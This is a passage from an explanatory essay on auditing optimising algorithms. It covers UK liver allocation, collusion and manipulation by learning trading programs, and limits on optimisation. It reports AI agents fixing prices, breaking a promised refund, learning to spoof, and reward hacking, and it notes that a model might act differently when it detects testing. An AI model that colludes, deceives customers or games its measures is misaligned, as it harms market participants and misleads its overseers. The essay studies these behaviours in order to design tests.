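This audit tested whether the score identified the patients in greatest need, but not the health systems' assumption that those patients would gain most from extra care. The Kenyan cash grants showed how much the people in greatest need can differ from those who benefit most.

### How the UK chose its liver score

The UK's liver score was designed to capture both deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. Until 2018, livers were offered to transplant centres by geographic zone, and priority within each centre depended on patients' need. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, set up a working group in November 2013 to compare alternatives. According to its current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest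 survival from the day a patient joined it. Counting from that day matters because a system judged only on survival after surgery could look successful while people died waiting.

A program that ranks patients only by their risk of dying without a transplant may choose some who would also die soon after one. Ranking them only by survival after surgery may favour patients who could safely wait. In November 2014 the group recommended ranking by the difference between expected survival with a transplant and without one. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes separate models of survival on the list and after a transplant. It then simulates allocation by each model alone and by the two combined, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models.

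The resulting Transplant Benefit Score covers five years. Let $S_T(t)$ be the probability that a patient is alive $t$ years after receiving the liver on offer, and $S_W(t)$ the probability that they are alive after $t$ years on the list without a transplant. The score is then

$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt-\int_0^5 S_W(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average time a patient would live during those five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. When a liver becomes available, the program calculates the score for each eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The US lung score has a similar aim but awards separate points for urgency and survival.

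The scheme, which began on 20 March 2018, does not allocate every liver by score. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. For livers that reach the main adult list, a random draw sends about one in ten to patients with less typical conditions, known as variant syndromes. The program ranks these patients by waiting time. Their reserved share matches their proportion of new patients and acts as a constraint.

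### What the five-year limit leaves out

A study published in May 2024 used records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh to test how the score treats people of different ages. The researchers had complete data on 1,808 patients who were ill enough to qualify for the list. They also measured the severity of each patient's liver disease with UKELD, a UK score, and its European and American counterparts. The median UKELD was 56 both for patients aged 60 or over and for those aged 25 to 49. The other two measures did not differ by age either.

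The Transplant Benefit Score separated the two groups sharply.

| Median for each group | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival after a transplant, in days | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected survival without a transplant, in days | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The score rows differ slightly from the gap between the two survival figures because a median of differences need not equal the difference between medians. Almost all of the older group's lead comes from its shorter expected survival without a transplant. Expected survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum in both groups, so a younger patient has little room to score higher.

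As a result, an older patient with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, could score high enough that an offer was likely. Many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the time limit. Subtracting the survival figures gives the older group a gain of 1,336 days and the younger group 712, a difference of about 1.7 years. Suppose that three-quarters of each group are alive five years after a transplant. Suppose also that, without one, a sixth of the younger group and none of the older group would survive five years, and that those younger survivors would live three years more. If younger transplant survivors live $x$ years longer after that point than older ones, the two groups gain equally when

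$$0.75x=1.7+\tfrac16\times3$$

This gives $x\approx2.9$. People in their thirties and forties can normally expect to outlive people in their sixties by much more than three years, so a lifetime score would probably put the younger group first, even allowing for the lasting risks of a transplant.

That doesn't show that a lifetime score would allocate livers better. The formula compares a transplant now with no transplant, but NHS Blood and Transplant's annual report for 2024/25 found that about 70% of patients joining the list for a planned liver transplant received one within two years. Suppose an older and a younger patient both need a liver, and one is available today and another will arrive in a year. If only the younger patient can survive the wait, giving today's liver to the older patient saves both. A lifetime score might give it to the younger patient and save only one. But this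 argument fails if newly listed older patients keep moving ahead of the younger patient until the younger patient is also close to death.

Some evidence suggests that older patients do face a higher risk on the list. In the scheme's first full financial year, 7% of registered patients aged 60 or over died or left the list because they became too ill, compared with 3% of those under 50. These figures come from an NHS Blood and Transplant results paper of November 2021 and include cancer patients, who tend to be older. They support giving some weight to age when predicting urgency, but they don't show that a threefold difference in expected survival is correct. The Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predicted benefits inaccurate. They also found that the American and continental European allocation programmes in their comparison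 did not prioritise patients by age.

### Whether the scheme saved lives

The official case for the UK scheme rests on results for the whole waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths among waiting patients. Allen and colleagues found statistically significant falls in deaths on the list and improvements in survival from the date of listing after the scheme began.

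The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which NHS Blood and Transplant published internally for its advisers in October 2025, reports that 11% of adults who joined the list for a planned transplant in the three years to March 2017 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. The figure fell to 6% for those who joined in the scheme's first year and was 8% for those who joined in 2023/24. The 2023/24 figure was lower than before the scheme even though a smaller share of that group received a transplant within a year, 61% compared with 67%. Survival in the first year after surgery did not change significantly.

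These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score. National sharing of livers began at the same time, and a national list could save lives even with a different ranking rule. The Covid-19 pandemic also disrupted transplants from 2020.

NHS Blood and Transplant's simulations of the original score gave a total of 4,086 patient-years of life for 1,194 registrations, or about 3.4 years each. An average this low suggests that the total also excludes years beyond about the fifth. If so, it can't show whether the scheme sacrifices years that younger patients would have lived later. An audit of the time limit would need to measure outcomes over a longer period.

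### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

The scheme's monitoring committee was also concerned that the program was naming few liver cancer patients for offers. In November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant agreed to set up another working group. Its methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), describes problems with the estimates of survival without a transplant. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so there were few data for years two to five.

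The data were also selective because doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, who then dropped out of the waiting-list records just when their risk of death was high. Treating them like any other patient who left would make waiting look safer than it was. The original model corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who remained. If half of the patients in a given condition had received transplants, for example, each of the others would count twice. This correction made the estimates less precise.

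A technical choice about dates mattered even more. The model adjusted for the year in which each patient joined the list, but the data didn't cover the years in which new patients joined. The designers had to assign new patients an earlier joining year, and originally chose the first year in the data. To see the effect of this choice, the group ran 14 simulations using 559 donors and 1,194 registrations from 2018/19. Five of them show the range of results.

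| Version of the score | Deaths or removals because of worsening illness | Cancer patients' share of first-ranked places | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer data, new patients treated as joining in the earliest year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Newer data, new patients treated as joining in the latest year | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Newer data, new patients assigned to the latest group of years | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
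| Recommended version | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. With the same newer data, changing only the assumed year raised their share of first-ranked places from 3% to 21%. The two versions differed by six deaths or removals, so an auditor who looked only at total deaths would have missed most of this change.

The group rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers or for more than 21%, their share of the list. It therefore turned down the version with the fewest deaths. In effect, the group required an acceptable result for cancer patients and then looked at deaths, patient-years and whether the survival curves seemed realistic to doctors. The recommended version filled the gap in the data with survival curves based on published research. Compared with the original, it tripled cancer patients' share of first-ranked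 places but reduced estimated patient-years by 200, or 5%. The size of that reduction is uncertain because the group calculated patient-years for every version with survival estimates from one of the new models.

Helping cancer patients also lowered the priority of other patients. Patients aged 60 or over made up 33% of registrations and had received 38% of the transplants in the comparison. The recommended version gave them 45%, while the share going to patients under 50 fell from 29% to 24%. This made the complaint about age harder to answer. The working group attributed the shift to cancer patients being older.

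NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the updated estimates on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussions with the monitoring committee, it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the scores of patients without cancer. The ninety-month review also records an unplanned change in September 2019, when an untested alteration entered the liver scheme alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes. The alteration affected the number of patients the program named and stayed in place for eight days. Running the same past cases before and after every software update could catch that kind of error.

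### Cancer patients and the 2025 review

The ninety-month review reports cancer patients' outcomes by quarter. Adding up the quarters gives the yearly figures below, which show what happened within a year of joining the list. "Too ill" means a patient left the list because their condition had worsened.

| Year joined | Cancer patients transplanted | All adults transplanted | Cancer patients who died or became too ill | All adults who died or became too ill |
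|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17, before the scheme | 74% | 67% | 8% | 11% |
| 2018/19 | 80% | 74% | 8% | 6% |
| 2020/21 | 55% | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 64% | 59% | 8% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 67% | 60% | 11% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 68% | 61% | 10% | 8% |

Cancer patients were more likely than average to receive a transplant in the scheme's first year, even though the score seldom put them first. Centres may have compensated by choosing them for livers that the score did not allocate. An audit of the score can therefore lead to a different conclusion from an audit of patients' outcomes, and a reform that removes the centres' discretion could expose a problem that their choices had masked.

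Since the 2022 revision, cancer patients have still received transplants more often than average, but slightly more of them have died or become too ill for one. The numbers are small (16 of 164 patients in 2023/24). Their transplant rate had also begun to recover from the pandemic before the revision, so we can't tell from the table how much the new estimates helped.

In April 2025, concerns about younger patients led a group of charities to call for independent experts to review the calculation and for its publication in a form patients could understand (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. According to the charity's September 2025 response to a draft of the official review (PSC Support, *NLOS*), the draft recommended that the scheme stop using age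 as an unadjusted factor and move to a score based on need, including quality of life. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating patients' scores.

A score based on need would reopen the choice made in 2014 to rank patients by benefit. The charity acknowledged that quality of life also lacks a well-tested measure for this purpose. It asked NHS Blood and Transplant to let centres keep choosing recipients for livers outside the score until a new system had proved fair. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin.

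## Testing whether a profitable trading algorithm harms the market

Hospitals can compare an allocation score with what later happened to their patients, but a trading firm's own accounts show only whether its program makes money. To learn whether the program also harms the market, the firm has to measure what happens to prices and other traders.

### When private profit serves the public

Suppose a share trades at 50 dollars and a trader works out that it is worth 51.20. The trader can profit by buying until the price reaches 51.20, and this buying raises the price. Savers who then sell get a fairer price, and companies and lenders can make decisions using better information.

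In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a market as a system that processes information, although each trader wants only a return. The argument depends on at least four conditions.

1. Traders profit by finding out what an asset is worth, not by predicting or provoking other people's orders.
2. They compete, so nobody gains by acting on only part of what they know.
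3. No trader can gain by pushing the price away from its proper level.
4. Traders differ enough that a shock doesn't make them all sell at once.

The first condition often fails among human traders. If a share is already cheap but a large fund has more to sell, a trader who expects those sales can profit by selling too, which lowers the price further.

Profit is a proxy for a good market. The firm can measure its profit almost perfectly, but profit doesn't reflect how accurate prices are, how much trading costs everyone else or how well the market can absorb a shock.

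### Why two informed traders gain by holding back

In an invented example, two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Gap left between price and value | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40 cents | $16,000 | $16,000 |
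| Both hold back | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60 cents | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only the second holds back | 45,000 | 30,000 | 45 cents | $20,250 | $13,500 |

When the traders hold back, each earns 12.5% more, and the people who sell to them receive 20 cents less per share. The price moves only halfway to the share's value, instead of two-thirds of the way.

In a single round, either trader would earn more by ceasing to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can prevent this. A trader who stops cooperating gains 2,250 dollars in that round. If the other trader then competes for the next two rounds, the first loses 2,000 dollars in each, or about 3,700 in total if each round of delay reduces a dollar's value by 5%. Two people would normally need to talk to set up such an arrangement, but programs that learn from their own profits may not need to communicate.

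### Simulated traders that learned to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests learning programs in a simulated market of this kind. In each round, two programs receive the exact value of a new asset and choose one of 15 order sizes. A noise trader places a random order. A market maker uses data from the last 10,000 rounds to set a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding stock. The remaining investors ignore news about the asset's value and buy more when the price is low.

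Each program uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates, $Q(s,x)$, for the long-run profit from placing order $x$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the new asset's value. After earning a profit of $\pi$ and reaching situation $s'$, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right]$$

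The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01, so each new result counted for 1% of the updated estimate. The discount factor $\rho$ was 0.95. The programs chose their orders mostly at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. They couldn't communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and placed average profit on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. When noise was low, the programs reached about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level.

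The programs earned their extra profit by learning to retaliate. When the researchers disturbed the price slightly, the programs carried on as before, but after a larger disturbance both traded aggressively in the next round and, more weakly, in the one after. Their response was about the same size for medium and very large disturbances, as in economists' models of cartels that punish any price beyond a set trigger. Forcing one program to trade more aggressively for a round had a similar effect, and both lost money in the following round. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, because neither program could detect that the other had traded more aggressively.

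When noise was high, the programs again earned well above the competitive level, but when one was forced to deviate, the other did not respond. The high profits came from a learning error. A large order exposes a program to a large loss if the noise trader trades in the same direction. After such a loss, the program lowers its estimate for that order and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit raises the estimate, but the program then keeps placing the order until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Over time, both programs stop placing aggressive orders, and each earns more because the other has stopped. Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

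Extra profit was lowest at intermediate levels of noise. The retaliation route also requires many investors who ignore news. When there are few, a program can't infer enough from prices about what the other program did, and only the over-caution route remains.

Under both routes, higher extra profit came with less accurate prices and lower liquidity, which is the market's ability to absorb an order without much disturbance. The information in prices is measured as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. A complete cartel in the two-trader example would remove 44% of the information by this measure. Who loses depends on how noisy the market is. With low noise, each program earned about 54 units a round, almost all of it from the investors who ignore news. With high noise, those investors lost about 88 units a round in total, and the noise traders lost about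 20.

### Learning speed, realism and the word "collusion"

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, including a final million in which their strategies had to stay unchanged. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that would take between 3.5 and 8,500 years, so no firm could train a program this way in a live market.

Dou and colleagues reply that funds already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them, and that a server with 400 processor cores completed a whole experiment in no more than six hours. This answers the objection about time, but a fund's simulator is built on its own guesses about its rivals, so two programs trained separately may not recognise each other's signals or threats. Over-caution is more likely to persist in a real market, because each program can learn it from its own losses.

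The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. It has two traders, who know exactly what each asset is worth, and its rules never change. Extra profit fell as the number of programs rose to nine, although in the low-noise market the decline began only at about four. Retaliation is harder to sustain among many firms, but in some specialised markets only a handful of firms trade on the same information.

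Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the programs' behaviour "collusion", because the word means a secret agreement and the programs have made none. This objection to the word is fair and matters for the law, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

The remedy depends on whether the cause is retaliation or over-caution. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also trained Q-learning traders and found over-caution. A program forced to trade more aggressively gained 23% of a round's competitive profit, and its rival never reacted. The problem went away when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed. The over-cautious programs had been failing to maximise profit, so a better learning method made the market more competitive. Where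 programs retaliate, better learning could have the opposite effect. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting programs' memory, which would make retaliation harder, could also make over-caution worse.

### Programs that learned to move the price

A basic Q-learner reacts to its current situation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes newer work by Goldstein and the same colleagues, in which the programs can also plan by predicting how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The simulated market now includes trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen.

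After good news, the planning programs bought together until the price was well above the asset's value, then sold to the trend-followers as the price fell. Suppose news raises a share's value from $50 to $51. Traders who buy only until the price reaches $51 pay $50.50 on average and gain $0.50 a share. If they keep buying until it reaches $51.50, they pay $50.75 on average. If they then wait for trend-followers to push the price to $53 and sell at an average of $52, they gain $1.25 a share. The trend-followers are left with shares worth $51 that they bought for more.

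This scheme is harder to sustain than holding back, for two reasons given by Dou (2026) in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whichever program failed to help. The programs overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on the destabilising strategy when trend-following was strong, so the result may not hold in a market with few trend-followers. The simpler programs that only reacted didn't produce the same pattern.

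A trading program can learn to manipulate a market on its own. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd first trained a program to recognise spoofing, the fake-order trick from the share-selling example, using a simulated trader hand-coded to spoof. Byrd then replaced that trader with one trained on profit alone, which learned spoofing as its best strategy. Next, Byrd used the recogniser's output to lower the new trader's reward whenever its orders looked like spoofing. The trader stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. This method penalises spoofing rather than banning it, and works only for tricks that the recogniser has learned to spot.

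In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied a trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market trades. When the trader manipulated the benchmark, it earned less from trading but gained much more on those holdings. An auditor who looked only at its trading account would see poor results and might miss the manipulation. The test therefore has to include everything the firm owns whose value depends on the price.

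### Three traders defined by their rewards

The experiments described so far rewarded every program in the same way. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) instead defines three types of trader by what each is rewarded for. All three are rewarded for return adjusted for volatility, minus trading costs and a penalty for holding assets in a crash. The "rational arbitrageur" is also penalised for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" gets a bonus for frequent trading and gives little weight to later rewards. The "herd-follower" gets a bonus for holding more when the price has been rising.

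The researchers trained these traders on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. The herd-followers had the most frequent bad spells, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. The arbitrageurs that traded had the most volatile returns but not the longest bad spells, so a regulator who treated volatility as a sign of harm would have picked the wrong type.

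These results come from a pilot with one training run for each setup. On two of the currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing, which avoided its penalties but made it useless. The programs also traded at recorded prices that their orders couldn't move, so the experiment shows what happens to each type of trader, but not how it affects others.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, supplies a theory of that second question. Let $r_t$ be the change in price in period $t$, and let $\eta_t$ be random news with standard deviation $s$. Then

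$$r_t=\beta\,\text{sign}(r_{t-1})+\eta_t$$

$\beta$ is positive if herd-followers dominate, so that each move tends to continue, and negative if traders who bet against the last move dominate, so that moves tend to reverse. The overall spread of price changes is the same for $\beta$ and $-\beta$, so measures such as volatility and value at risk don't distinguish the two markets. But if $\beta$ has the same magnitude as $s$ and the news is normally distributed, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the reversing market. Runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the reversing market.

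A simple test is to count how many price changes go in the same direction as the one before. If more than half do, that suggests herding. When $\beta$ is a fifth of $s$, about 670 price changes are enough to get the answer right at least 95% of the time. The formula assumes that news arrives independently. In the real cryptocurrency data, large hourly falls did cluster, but mainly because volatile hours tend to come together. A test on real prices has to allow for that.

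Aldridge also asks what a profit-seeking program would do in a market that already contains a herd. In this model, betting against the herd loses money, while trading with it can be profitable, and more so when other programs do the same. Programs therefore tend to join the herd all together or not at all. Market makers, who earn the spread, can absorb the herd's orders and steady the price. But they leave at once when too many programs trade with the herd, and return only after the number of those programs has fallen well below the level that drove them out. A herd-following program's own bad spells last at most two periods, even though its trades prolong the market's bad spells, so testing it on its own results can understate the harm it does.

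### Language models told to maximise profit

A firm can also give a language model its objective in plain words. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, told to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In February 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. In a version with competing machines, the model arranged to fix prices with its rivals. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

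The words "whatever it takes" may have encouraged this. *When Agents Collude* (2026) isolates the effect of the instruction more cleanly by giving the same simulated portfolio manager three different ones. The first is a neutral request to manage the portfolio in the company's interest. The second adds, "You will be evaluated only based on how much profit you make." The third encourages the model to "Cheat, lie, deceive, break laws, and take high risks". If the model breaks the law only under the third, it is following instructions, but if it also does so under the second, the profit target alone was enough to cause it.

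Telling a model not to collude may not help customers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which a version of the DeepSeek model played both firms. An instruction to collude raised the profitability of collusion by 38%. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered profits but raised average prices, because the firms charged more than even a monopolist would want to. This left both the firms and their customers worse off. When told to minimise profit, the model still seemed to treat making a loss as unacceptable.

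Tran and Yu tested thirteen language models without further training, and also trained some smaller ones. They instructed the models to maximise total profit, and never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. To test whether the threat of punishment kept prices high, they copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to undercut or trade more aggressively for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Even a firm that maximises only today's profit matches between 29% and 44% of a rival's price cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

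| Program | Market | Position between competition (0) and a cartel (1) | Rival's response when one program breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Trading | 0.04 | None |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | Trading | 1.21 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | Pricing | 1.23 | Matches the cut in full |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | Pricing | 1.17 | None |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | Pricing | 1.16 | Matches the cut in full |

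The last two programs charged almost the same prices and, when paired with copies of themselves, made the same profits. Only the second could punish a rival for undercutting, and it learned to do so in four of nine training runs. Of the nine untrained models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

Some of the high scores were accidents. One trained trader simply ordered an amount equal to the asset's value, whatever the state of the market. Under Tran and Yu's formula, two traders who follow this rule score

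$$4\left(1-\frac{\sqrt2}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the amount of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. The same rule scores −1.7 at a $d$ of 1, which looks like fierce competition, and 1.2 at a $d$ of 2, which looks like a cartel. An auditor who tested it in only one market could reach either conclusion. A trader that had worked out its best order would have changed it when the amount of noise changed.

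### Hall's two programs

Hall's speech uses a thought experiment with two programs to explore what could happen if neural networks chose and carried out trades themselves. The views in it are his own, not the Bank's.

The first algorithm, "Val", trades on what assets are worth. It makes prices more accurate in normal times, so investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Rival firms copy the design that works best. Hall compares the result with the 1990s, when many firms hired mathematicians to make similar trades with borrowed money. Crises in Asia and Russia then nearly destroyed Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. Val could satisfy the first three conditions for useful profit-seeking and still fail the fourth.

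The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If it learns that its largest profits come during market turmoil, it has an incentive to make turmoil worse. It might behave well until a shock arrives, so a long record of normal trading would reveal very little about whether it is harmful. Human traders have the same incentive, and market-abuse rules exist partly to restrain it.

The planning experiments since then support part of this argument. They show programs learning to exaggerate a price move because doing so is profitable, but they have not yet shown a program behaving quietly for years and then amplifying a crisis. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned again in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

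### A test plan

Hall proposed training such programs in simulated markets with many agents, teaching them the regulator's rule book, setting tight loss limits, and having a human who can switch them off. He also wanted stress tests that look for hidden incentives as well as losses. A firm could combine these proposals with the experiments above into a plan to follow before it lets a program trade.

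1. **Build a market with many agents.** Include rivals trained separately from the candidate, trend-followers, and market makers who can withdraw. Run the market with the candidate and again with a simple trader in its place, using the same news both times. Compare the accuracy of prices, the cost of trading, the length of runs of falling prices and the losses of each group.
2. **Force one program to break ranks.** If its rivals retaliate and it ends up worse off, threats are holding the high profits in place. If nobody reacts and it gains, look for a learning error. Repeat the test with different amounts of noise and different numbers of traders.
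3. **Search for harmful shocks.** Have a second program look for the news, order or sudden withdrawal that makes the candidate do the most damage. Ordinary historical scenarios aren't enough, because a neural network can react very differently to two almost identical situations.
4. **Repeat everything after retraining.** New training can overwrite old lessons, and contact with other learning programs can change what a program does. Keep some scenarios secret from the developers, so that nobody trains the candidate to pass them.

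For the third step, the firm can divide the largest fall in price with the candidate by the largest fall with the simple trader. Suppose bad news should lower a price by 2%. If the largest fall is 2.5% with the simple trader and 3.4% with the candidate, the ratio is 1.36, so the fall is about a third larger with the candidate. Before it sees any results, the firm should choose the highest ratio it will accept.

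More test runs let the firm rule out lower failure rates. If a candidate passes 300 randomly drawn shocks without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of shocks of that kind. With 30 shocks, the firm can be equally confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Neither figure covers shocks that the simulator can't produce, and a language model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The firm therefore still needs loss limits, monitoring and an off switch once the program is trading.

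### How close such agents are to real use

Human traders told the financial news site Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic traders were "a long way off", citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). These traders have jobs to protect, but Hall also found trading firms cautious in 2024. Some used neural networks to look for trading signals, then put the signals into simpler programs whose behaviour they could predict. A Dutch regulator's survey, which Hall cites, found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simple statistical models, though most of them thought reinforcement learning promising.

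Reinforcement learning is already used for narrower tasks. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and that leading hedge funds increasingly use AI to carry out trades.

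## Limiting how hard the algorithm optimises

When a trading program fails a market test or an allocation score fails an audit, the designer can look for a better objective. Often there isn't one, so the designer has to keep an imperfect measure and limit how hard the program optimises it. The simplest limits forbid or discourage particular results. Others correct the scores, stop training early or keep the program close to behaviour that people already trust.

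### Constraints and penalties

A program that is penalised for a harmful action will still take it if the forecast gain is large enough. Suppose a trading program forecasts a gain of $g$ dollars per share, and its reward subtracts $\phi q^2$ for a holding of $q$ shares. Its best holding is $g/(2\phi)$. If the designer sets $\phi$ so that the program holds 10,000 shares when the forecast gain is one cent per share, it will hold 500,000 when the forecast is 50 cents. That forecast may be wrong, and the more it overstates the gain, the more excess shares the program holds. A position limit of 20,000 shares caps the holding whatever the forecast.

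The limit costs the fund money whenever a large forecast is right. It also covers only the harm it specifies. A limit on one company's shares doesn't stop the program from buying options on them, or shares in a similar company that tend to fall at the same time. The more profit the limit rules out, the more the program gains by finding such a substitute.

A minimum share for a disadvantaged group works in the same way. It could protect the Kenyan widows whom a program that maximises benefit might pass over. Suppose a charity has 100 grants and its program would give 10 to widows. With a penalty of 2 points for each grant to widows short of 30, the program moves a grant to a widow only if the switch reduces predicted gain by less than 2 points. A constraint that widows receive at least 30 grants guarantees all 30. If the 20 switches reduce predicted gain by 3 points each on average, the total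 falls by 60 points, and the designer can show that figure to whoever chose the minimum. But the program will choose the widows with the highest predicted gains, so the poorest widows may still get nothing.

*IR$^3$* (2026), a study of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), describes a penalty that adjusts itself during training. The penalty rises while the average amount of hacking is above a ceiling and falls when it is below. The designer sets the ceiling and doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be. The ceiling applies to an average, so some breaches remain. That may be acceptable for a minimum share measured over a year, but not for a ban on fake orders.

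### Shrinking noisy estimates

Shrinkage corrects for luck by moving each estimate $\hat v_i$ towards a common value $m$, such as the average of all the options:

$$\tilde v_i=m+\frac{a}{a+b}(\hat v_i-m)$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the true values and $b$ is the variance of the errors. If the true values and errors are normal and independent, $\tilde v_i$ is the average true value of options with the same estimate as option $i$.

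Estimated returns of 8% and 4% led an optimiser to hold 200% of one of the two similar shares and −100% of the other. If the true gap between such shares is typically 2 percentage points and the error in the estimated gap is typically 4, the fraction of the estimated gap to keep is 2²/(2² + 4²), or one-fifth. The estimated gap then shrinks from 4 points to 0.8, and the holdings become 80% and 20%, much closer to the equal split that was best.

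As with the two liver patients, shrinkage rarely changes which option comes first, but it helps the program decide how much to stake or whether to prefer a safe alternative. It also makes the program invest too little in a share that really is exceptional. Shrinkage fails against rare, enormous errors. In the charity example, where a typing error added thousands of points to one project in 1,000, moving every figure halfway to the average would leave the mistyped projects at the top.

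### Stopping before true performance falls

If a designer can measure true performance during training, they can keep the last version of the program from before performance starts to fall. This requires regular measurements of real outcomes, which may be expensive or take years to obtain.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward, which limits how much they can differ. Training stops when another step could lower a possible true reward within that limit. The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it has to allow for the worst case, so it often stopped training far too soon. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

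Measuring performance during training can also miss a decline that starts later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people who intend to manipulate a measure won't want to begin until testing is over.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Developers of language models often train a new policy $\pi$ to score well while staying close to a trusted one, $\pi_0$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in simplified form is

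$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r(a)]-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies are identical and about 2.1 for a policy that chooses at random from the best eighth of the trusted policy's actions. The best policy under this objective multiplies each trusted probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

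This is a penalty, so a large enough error in the score can still overcome it. Suppose the trusted policy takes a harmful action once in 1,000 times, all other actions have the same score, and $\beta$ is 5. If the proxy overrates the harmful action by 20 points, the new policy takes it 5% of the time. If the error is 50 points, the new policy takes it 96% of the time.

A stronger penalty can prevent useful learning. *ARMOR* (2026) found that training stalled when $\beta$ was 1.0, because the penalty discouraged good and bad departures alike. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that methods tied to a reference policy often couldn't both avoid reward hacking and learn the best policy. The paper's method screens each training update by forecasting its effects, and it reached the best possible results in the paper's test settings.

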